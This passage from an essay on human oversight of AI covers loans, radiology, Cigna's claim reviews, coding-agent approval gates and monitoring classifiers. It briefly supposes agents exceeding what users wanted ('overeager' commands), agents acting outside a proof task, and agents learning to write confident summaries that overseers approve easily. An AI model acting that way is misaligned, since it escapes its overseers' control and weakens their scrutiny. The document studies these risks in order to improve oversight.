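Search results give a fact-checker something to read, and a heatmap directs a radiologist back to part of the image, but a verdict with a confidence figure does neither. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking experiment, also compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages retrieved from other sources, and found that people relied too much on the AI. ChatGPT's explanations included its verdict on each claim, while people given only the passages had to reach their own.

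The argument applies less well to the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning. They could compare each step with the image, yet they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who saw almost no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), so many of them probably weren't checking the steps. Even when an explanation can be verified, checking it can take too much work. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

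Faithfulness still matters when the reason for a decision can make it unlawful or unfair. Suppose the bank's system marks the plumber down because of his nationality but displays a missed phone payment as the reason. The officer checks the payment, finds that he missed it, and confirms the refusal without noticing the discrimination. To find it, the bank would have to compare the system's decisions on otherwise similar applicants of different nationalities, which no officer can do from one file.

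### Does routine use weaken the reviewer's skill?

Independent evidence is useful only to someone who can judge it, and a reviewer may lose that ability if the system does most of the looking. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

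Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Because the study compared two periods, something other than the AI may have caused the drop. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, though the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

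*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last period.

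The Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using the AI, while the Polish study measured doctors who still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be little help to the bank, whose officers use its system every day and, like the Polish doctors, have not stopped. To see whether the officers' judgement is getting worse, the bank could have them assess some applications without the system's score and compare those assessments with earlier ones.

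### What would each rule have to show the reviewer?

An organisation can meet several of the oversight requirements on paper without giving the reviewer the means to catch a mistake.

| Requirement | What might be enough on paper | What the reviewer would need in order to catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ability to interpret the output | An explanation of what a score means | The facts behind the score, the documents they came from, and error rates for similar people |
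| US clinician test | A plain-language account of the inputs, method and validation | The patient's own results beside the recommendation, with missing data and the relevant guidelines |
| Pentagon directive, explainable technology | Engineers who can explain and audit the system | The source and age of the target information, and any evidence against the system's classification |
| Bare approval gate | A proposal and a button | The full file, preferably before the system's recommendation |

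The Joint Research Centre's participants could interpret the generic AI's output quite well because they knew which characteristics it favoured and by how much, but they could not tell whether a particular applicant would perform better than it predicted. The AI Act's duty to enable correct interpretation would help the bank's officer more if the provider also had to tell her how often the system wrongly refuses self-employed people. Without that figure, she may understand the plumber's score exactly but not know how far to trust it.

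The US test comes closest to the verification argument, but it would not exempt the mammography systems because they analyse medical images. For other software, a fluent summary of the reasoning would be a weak basis for review unless the clinician could check it against the patient's record and the guidelines.

An engineer can satisfy the Pentagon directive's demand for explainable technology months before a battle, even if the operator who approves a target sees only how the system classified it. A general account of how the computer recognises missiles would have helped the Patriot crew much less than a warning that the Tornado's flight path was starting to look wrong for a missile.

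If a rule requires only an officer's approval, the bank doesn't have to show the officer anything except the proposal. The Milan researchers suggest that radiologists record their own impression of an image before seeing the AI's. But in their study, when the AI's wrong advice came after the first reading, radiologists switched to it from a correct rating in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed wrong advice that came first. If the bank had its officers record their own judgement first, it could at least see when they switched, and could send disagreements to a second officer.

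Keeping the two judgements separate also makes the officer less likely to repeat the system's errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combined human and AI answers were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI systems made different errors. However, the officer will need longer to assess each application from scratch.

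None of this is possible if a vendor refuses to disclose what its system used. A bank that buys a credit score therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the inputs and test results, or enough information of its own to assess the applicant without them.

### Can a good record replace understanding?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. By the same reasoning, a hospital could rely on an opaque AI system that had performed well in tests, and requiring a doctor to understand and approve each output might harm patients.

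Good evidence supports this reply. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had its help, and developers have since produced much stronger models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

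Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from many more tasks. According to MIT Sloan, they analysed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations were more promising where people outperformed the AI. Adding a reviewer to a more accurate system can therefore make the results worse. If the bank's system gets 15 of 300 decisions wrong, and an officer corrects nine of them but overturns 14 correct ones, the bank ends up with 20 errors.

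But a test record covers only the conditions tested. A loan system that performs well on salaried applicants may do badly on plumbers, and the average will barely show it if few plumbers apply. Whether a system is reliable enough also depends on where the user sets the threshold. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a mammography study in which an AI caught 74.4% of cancers when only its highest risk category counted as positive, against 88.6% for radiologists. Counting intermediate risk as well raised the AI's figure to 94.0%, but it would have called back 41.8% of the women for further tests, up from 14.0%.

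Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to test, or only one of the things to test. The Joint Research Centre's discriminatory models were more accurate than its fair ones, so a bank that chose by accuracy alone would have picked a discriminatory model. A vendor's secret test results give a hospital much less reason to trust a system than results that an independent body has checked on the hospital's own patients.

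Even a convincing record is a reason to rely on the system rather than on the officer who signs its decisions. If she cannot recognise a wrong refusal, her approval does not make the system more accurate, and the bank would do better to treat the decision as automated and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. She could then spend her time on the cases where her judgement is most likely to help. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. The bank could try something similar by sending its officers the applications on which the system has low confidence, but only after checking that its confidence really is lower when it is wrong. If the system refuses the plumber with high confidence because its training data included few applicants like him, the officer will not see his application.

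## What is left of oversight when one person must approve or watch very many actions?

A loan officer with ten minutes for each application and the applicant's accounts in front of her may catch most of the system's mistakes. She can still fail as an overseer if there are too many applications. The number of people an approval gate needs is easy to estimate:

*reviewers needed = decisions per day × minutes per decision ÷ minutes of review each person can do per day*

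Reviewing the bank's 300 daily applications at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If an officer can manage six hours of careful reading a day, the bank needs nine officers. If applications rise to 3,000 a day, it needs 84. With only nine, each application gets just over a minute, even though every case is as clear as before and could wait until tomorrow. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 1120 limits the number of cases per reviewer.

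Anyone who knows how many decisions a person signed and how many hours she worked can calculate the most time she could have spent on each, on average.

### Why do people miss rare errors?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with a search task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. An officer who has learned to expect correct decisions may therefore search too little from the first file of a shift, whereas the vigilance decrement sets in as the shift goes on.

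Suppose 10% of the bank's 300 daily decisions are wrong and the officers catch 80% of the errors. They correct 24 and miss six. The bank then improves its system until only 1% of decisions are wrong, and the officers' detection rate falls to 60%. They now correct about two errors a day and miss about one. Customers are better off, but each correction takes about 28 hours of review instead of two, which gives managers an obvious reason to shorten the reviews.

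### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for certain tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on the claim is on a list of those that justify the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 using a system called PxDx. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

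The table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed for slower reviews, assuming each worked 340 hours in the two months. The four-minute figure comes from Cigna's dashboards for prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay. According to an article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to review those cases well.

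| Time per denial | Total for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Fewer than one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 15 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 hours | 59 |

One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to ProPublica. Even if she had spent 340 hours doing nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each. This calculation relies on the spreadsheet's counts but not on the 1.2-second average. Former Cigna doctors said these counts were total denials, and the company did not answer detailed questions about them.

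Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that uses neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. On its newsroom page, the company added that it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost procedures, after the patient has been treated. The software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and doctors can resubmit the rest with a corrected code or appeal.

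This reply is partly reasonable. If a published list settles whether a claim qualifies, a doctor's signature adds little, and an automatic refusal that is easy to correct might serve patients just as well. But Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims that don't match, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a review. The list didn't settle every case either. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

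Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so it would never have heard about most such mistakes. Its monthly scorecards showed medical directors how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, which does little to indicate how many they got wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, let part of the case proceed. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the software. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed some claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits. He also dismissed three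 plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

The ruling helps anyone challenging rubber-stamped decisions, but it is narrower than the quotation suggests. Drozd was interpreting the wording of particular insurance plans, and at that stage he had to decide only whether the patients' case was plausible. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties had mostly finished exchanging documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that they complete their arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action by March 2027, and mentions a parallel suit in Connecticut.

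### Agents that ask permission

AI agents that write software often ask the user before they run a command or edit a file. A long task can produce a great many of these approval gates. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of such requests, according to a summary of the company's data on the website jc-aiwiki.

The summary treats this figure as a sign that people pay less attention as requests accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue. That may be true, but careful users would also approve most requests from a reliable agent. To measure how well users oversee the agent, Anthropic would need to know how many of the harmful requests they refused.

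Anthropic responded by automating much of the approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether each command may run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Whether this is safer than asking people depends on how many overeager commands people would have approved.

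*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that constantly having to approve an agent's actions makes people worse at overseeing it. The user has to do her own work while judging the agent's plans, tools and commands, which appear faster than she can read them. She starts approving by habit, practises the underlying task less and becomes less able to recognise a mistake. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken her scrutiny further.

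The position paper presents no new data, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. Experienced developers do take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Evidence that people lose skills is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies illustrate. The training loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it happens in a deployed agent.

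One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference makes the job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. A conflict of interest is harder to overcome through training. A developer who wants her program finished by five o'clock has a reason not to stop the agent working on it, so the paper recommends giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

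### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes people who reviewed an AI system's work afterwards instead of approving it in advance. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the chatbot should have behaved. The course produced 2,493 interactions. At five reviews each per week, the tutors would have reviewed 480 over twelve weeks, about a fifth of the total.

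The tutors had a manageable workload and were mostly free to work as they liked, but they found the task repetitive and came to see it as a chore. They couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, partly because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them shape the chatbot. They also disagreed about what good behaviour was. One tutor noticed that what looked like a problem in one chat seemed to be the opposite in another.

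After two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with colleagues and message students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the chatbot's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing most, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. The researchers conclude that an interface can't supply a missing standard for what the system ought to do, so someone has to set that standard and take responsibility for it.

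The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so its findings may not apply to other workplaces. The researchers also studied how the work felt and did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the tutors caught. But the results are a warning for any organisation that plans to replace approval with later review, because even a light workload didn't keep people interested. If tutors use the popular filter to choose conversations they find stimulating, their findings also no longer represent the chatbot's ordinary behaviour.

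### One researcher and dozens of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one researcher directed dozens of AI agents for 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify. A person reading one line a second, without sleeping, would need about 150 days to read them all.

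The researcher was in command in the Expert Group's sense, with authority over whether and how to use the agents. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the researcher solved the problem by moving them to a platform that mapped which statements still needed proofs. A person can see from such a map what is finished and what is stuck. Lean could also confirm that the final proof was valid, even though nobody had read most of it.

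Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) counts 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher could not have known how the agents proved each one, or why they chose one route over another. Lean checks only the proof, so it could not reveal whether an agent had done something on its computer unrelated to mathematics.

Few tasks have such a reliable checker. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler could build the Linux operating system, which is an impressive test, but a compiler can pass it and still mistranslate other programs. The bank has even less to rely on, because no program can prove that the plumber would have repaid his loan.

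In a second experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. People had chosen the 60 statements to prove, supplied some earlier results and confined each agent to an isolated computer without internet access. A classifier took the place of a human approver, checking every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

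### Which labels survive high volume?

Being in the loop is easy to fake at high volume because neither Baum and Laux's definition nor Singapore's requires the reviewer to consider each case. If ProPublica's account is right, no PxDx denial went out without a doctor's signature, so a doctor was a necessary cause of each denial, as Baum and Laux's definition requires. Singapore's definition requires a person to actively approve a decision before it goes ahead, and one click approving 50 denials arguably meets that requirement.

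On-the-loop oversight copes better with volume because most actions go ahead without anyone's approval, but the supervisor has less time to consider each one as the volume grows. If the bank's supervisor watches 300 decisions over an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, and at 3,000 a day she has less than ten. She still has the power to stop every letter, and the rule as worded gives the bank no reason to hire a second supervisor.

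People in command don't need to look at individual decisions, so volume alone doesn't remove their authority, but it does make them depend on totals. The bank's lending committee can act on a rise in refusals of self-employed people only if somebody counts those refusals separately. Cigna's scorecards counted denials, and a committee that saw only those figures might have concluded that the process was working well.

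### What does each remedy give up?

The usual remedy, which Singapore's framework for agents also suggests, is to require approval only for consequential or irreversible actions. This reserves the overseer's attention for those actions, but somebody has to classify actions in advance, and small harms can add up. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to its PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so a rule based on the size of each decision would probably not require approval for any of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem across agents, where harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into outcomes nobody wanted.

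Batching lets the overseer review several actions together. It works well when the actions are related, such as all the edits an agent made to fix one fault, because she can see whether the whole change makes sense. It isn't useful for fifty unrelated patients, because nothing about the first helps a doctor judge the second. Batching is also unsuitable when any step is irreversible, because the agent finishes the whole batch before anyone reviews it.

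Sampling does not protect every individual. If 1% of the bank's refusals are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The bank can use a large sample to estimate its error rate and correct the system, but this doesn't help an applicant whose file was not in the sample. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, the refusals outside the sample would still count as solely automated.

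Automated pre-screening can reduce the work far more. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of which are overeager, and a classifier with the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode sends a person every command it blocks. She would see about 48 commands, eight of them overeager. The share she should refuse would rise from one in a thousand to one in six, which should also weaken the prevalence effect. But about two overeager commands would run without human review.

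The screen's error rates can be hard to establish. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each of its own conversations for misuse and gives it a priority score for human review. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the method was measured against another classifier, these figures don't count harm that both systems missed. At a 1% false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take people more than 800 hours to read at five minutes each.

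PxDx was itself a pre-screen. Cigna said it removed 94% of the claims from the doctors' work, but the doctors still received more denials than they could have read. An organisation therefore has to set the screen's threshold by how many cases its staff can review properly, and accept that sending them fewer cases means missing more errors.

The bank also has to check the refusals that the screen doesn't flag, which it can do with seeded-error tests or random sampling. It could send its officers every flagged refusal, plus 30 a day chosen at random from the rest. After ten working days they would have read 300 unflagged refusals, which would give them a good chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of such refusals. If the sample included the plumber's refusal, an officer would read his accounts, but he might already have received the refusal letter by then.

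## What has to be true for a human overseer to make a difference?

An overseer can fail because she has too little time, too little evidence or too many cases. Even without these problems, she can fail if nobody acts on her corrections or she has no reason to care. Researchers have proposed several general accounts of what an overseer needs, but critics doubt that describing one person's abilities is enough.

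A single example can test all of these conditions. A hospital uses an AI tool to check head scans from its emergency department for bleeding in the brain. The tool labels each scan urgent or normal, and a radiologist on the night shift can change the label. One night, the tool labels a scan normal although the patient has a small bleed.

### Four conditions for one person

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. If she fails any of them, the patient may go untreated:

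- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. The radiologist spots the bleed and corrects the label, but the emergency department's screens go on showing the original one.
- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. Her corrections now get through, but she sees only the tool's label and not the scan.
- **Self-control** means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes paying attention. She has the scan in front of her, but it is the fourteenth hour of her shift and she can't concentrate.
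- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. She is rested and could open the scan, but the hospital ranks radiologists by speed, so she skips everything the tool calls normal.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, the radiologist who skips scans to improve her ranking is responsible for the missed bleed, but the one whose correction never arrived is not. The exhausted radiologist may not be responsible either, although whoever planned her shift might be.

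People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results measure how responsible people feel, which may differ from how much they could have done.

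The law addresses intentions least. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent in the AI Act, which largely regulates what people do rather than their motives. Yet bad incentives are common. A personnel manager who must both check a hiring system for unfairness and invite the strongest candidates may resist adding applicants whom the system ranked lower. Holding overseers accountable can also backfire. If the radiologist must write a report every time she overrides the tool, she may let a doubtful label stand.

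*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that stimulating work and more autonomy could encourage better intentions in overseers, but says that design can't rule out conflicting interests. The university tutors who reviewed a chatbot's conversations had a fair amount of freedom but still came to see the work as a chore.

The four conditions are easier to apply after a failure than before one. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. The radiologists who followed a wrong suggestion had the mammogram in front of them. Either they had sufficient knowledge and still erred, or they lacked it and nobody could have told by checking what was on their screens. The hospital can use the conditions to find obvious gaps, but it would need to test its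 radiologists to learn whether they catch missed bleeds.

### Does the system respond to human reasons?

In a 2018 paper on meaningful human control, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for both the system and the people around it. Like Sterz and colleagues, they draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The hospital sorts scans mainly to treat the patients in most danger first. A tool that sorts them by how likely they are to show blood might put a small, weeks-old bleed ahead of a large but less certain one. It would then fail to track the hospital's reason, even if a radiologist approved every label. A tool that sorted patients by danger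 could meet the condition without anyone watching it.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. In the hospital, different people could easily hold these two kinds of understanding. The vendor's engineers know that the tool misses small bleeds but don't expect to be held responsible for what happens to this patient, while the radiologist who signs the report expects to be held responsible for it but hasn't been told what the tool misses.

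This account explains how people can control a system that is too fast to supervise. A working limit on Knight Capital's trades, for example, would have responded to the firm's reason for setting it, without anyone having to react in time. The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. If a manager wants shorter queues and a patient wants a careful reading, somebody still has to decide which reason the tool should follow. Tracking is also hard to inspect, because an inspector has to know how the tool would behave in cases that haven't happened yet.

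### Who else is watching?

The radiologist sees one scan at a time, so she may never learn that the tool has missed forty small bleeds this year. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers, which the table applies to the hospital.

| Layer | Who might do it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist | Individual scans and reports | Correct this patient's result |
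| Systemic | The tool's developers and a clinical safety officer | Patterns over many scans | Retrain the tool or change how staff use it |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Patient reports, checked against legal and contractual duties | Order the developers to retrain the tool |

People in every layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Separating these steps helps to locate a failure. If a radiologist doesn't see a bleed, the problem is with monitoring, and better training or a clearer display might help her. If she sees it but can't change the label, the problem is with intervention, which training won't fix.

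Information also has to pass between the layers. If the radiologist corrects the label without reporting the error, this patient gets treatment but the tool will miss the next small bleed. A report lets the safety officer look for similar cases and lets a committee restrict the tool to patients for whom it works well.

This is a much broader idea of oversight than the one in the 2024 paper. Sterz and colleagues don't count monitoring a system's performance or making engineering decisions as oversight, even when the overseer also does this work. In the later framework, such work makes up most of the systemic layer. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer contributed to both papers, so the difference probably reflects a change of scope more than a disagreement.

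Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by completing a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other, which is useful to know before anyone uses the system. But they define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and a completed template can't show whether the oversight did either.

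### Is oversight an excuse for bad systems?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that many oversight rules do more to protect governments than the public. He examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that they all assume people can reliably correct an algorithm, and that most research contradicts this.

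His evidence on judges in particular suggests that an overseer needs more than causal power, because overriding a system can make the outcome worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions could override algorithms that assessed defendants before trial. They often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

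Green also objects that an oversight rule makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the score was good enough.

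He would put the burden of proof on the government. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is trustworthy. The agency would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first in experiments with members of the public and later with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would have to keep monitoring the overseers afterwards.

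This would prevent an agency from assuming that its staff will catch mistakes. However, Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, so his evidence has little bearing on a safety officer who studies results over several months. He also cites a favourable case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. This mixed record supports testing each arrangement, though laboratory tests might overstate how well a radiologist will perform at five in the morning.

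Green would object to some systems even if the overseer were perfect. If a city should not be using facial recognition to watch its residents, a careful officer who removes false matches makes the surveillance more accurate and harder to oppose.

### What is the person there to do?

Correcting errors is only one of nine purposes that Crootof and colleagues identify for keeping a human in the loop. A person may also back up the system when it fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it. The remaining purposes are to slow the system down, preserve human jobs, help others use the system, and show that somebody has done something about automation.

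These purposes require different powers. Someone whose only function is to bear liability doesn't need any. A doctor who explains a scan to the patient's family must understand the result but doesn't need to be able to change it. A patient may also value being able to speak to a doctor about a serious diagnosis, even if the doctor never catches an error. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are the wrong test for either job because they concern reducing risk.

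It is dangerous for an organisation to keep a person in the process for one purpose and claim the benefits of another. Michigan once used a system that accused people of unemployment fraud without any human involvement, and an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a human reviewed the case, 44% of accusations were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That might be enough if the aim was to give people a human to deal with, but a process in which 44% of accusations are wrong is still terrible at correcting errors.

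Adding a person to supply the judgement an algorithm lacks does not simply combine the strengths of both, because people behave differently when they work with a machine. A radiologist may search a scan less carefully because the tool has already checked it. Legislators often expect the strengths to add up, a mistake that Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the combined system, including its interface, training and organisation.

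### Who gets the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't directly display the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

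Newspapers mainly blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access, so they shouldn't bear moral responsibility for misjudging the water level.

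The Uber crash in Tempe is harder to judge, because the operator wasn't watching the road but her employer had also removed safeguards. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Sterz and colleagues hold that several parties can be responsible for the same risk, so the operator could have been at fault and still have taken blame that belonged partly to her employer.

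*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, because current law tends to distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products cause. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making scapegoats of overseers, since many failures are beyond their control. Both approaches would give companies a stronger reason to design oversight that works. But overseers who can never be liable might have less reason to stay alert, so the law should probably still hold them responsible for harm they could have prevented.

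### Should anyone trust the overseer?

Johann Laux argued in 2024 that institutions should plan for overseers to fail. Overseers, like public officials, may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies deal with this by building distrust into their institutions. For example, officials serve limited terms, and courts can review what they do. Laux adapts such principles to AI oversight. They include collective decisions, periodic mandates, transparency and a duty to justify decisions.

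The hospital could apply them by appointing overseers for a year at a time, renewing the appointment only if they perform well, and having two radiologists read difficult scans separately. It could also publish the number of bleeds they miss and let patients challenge a result.

Distrust also has drawbacks. The second radiologist's time is expensive, and each radiologist may rely on the other, as in the hiring case. Extra paperwork for overrides would encourage radiologists to agree with the tool. The hospital could reduce this by sometimes asking them to justify accepting a label too.

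### A person or an organisation?

These accounts differ on who or what to judge. Sterz and colleagues assess one overseer at a time, and their definition doesn't cover responsibility held by a group. Tracing also depends on finding at least one informed person. Green and Laux focus more on the institution, and Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as work that several organisations may share. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, think better structures alone won't be enough and want to develop people's capacity for oversight through education at every level, an approach they have yet to test.

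The hospital could pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose its radiologists are rested, well informed and conscientious, and can correct the tool's errors on any scan they open, but they receive only the scans that the tool labels urgent. Each radiologist oversees those scans effectively, but the patient with the small bleed is still sent home because the tool didn't label that scan urgent and no radiologist saw it.

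In another hospital, no single person has enough power and knowledge to oversee the tool. The radiologists can't change its settings, the safety officer sees only monthly figures, and the committee that can suspend it never looks at a scan. But the radiologists report every missed bleed, the officer notices the pattern, and the committee stops using the tool for patients with small bleeds in their history. This hospital may protect its patients better than the first.

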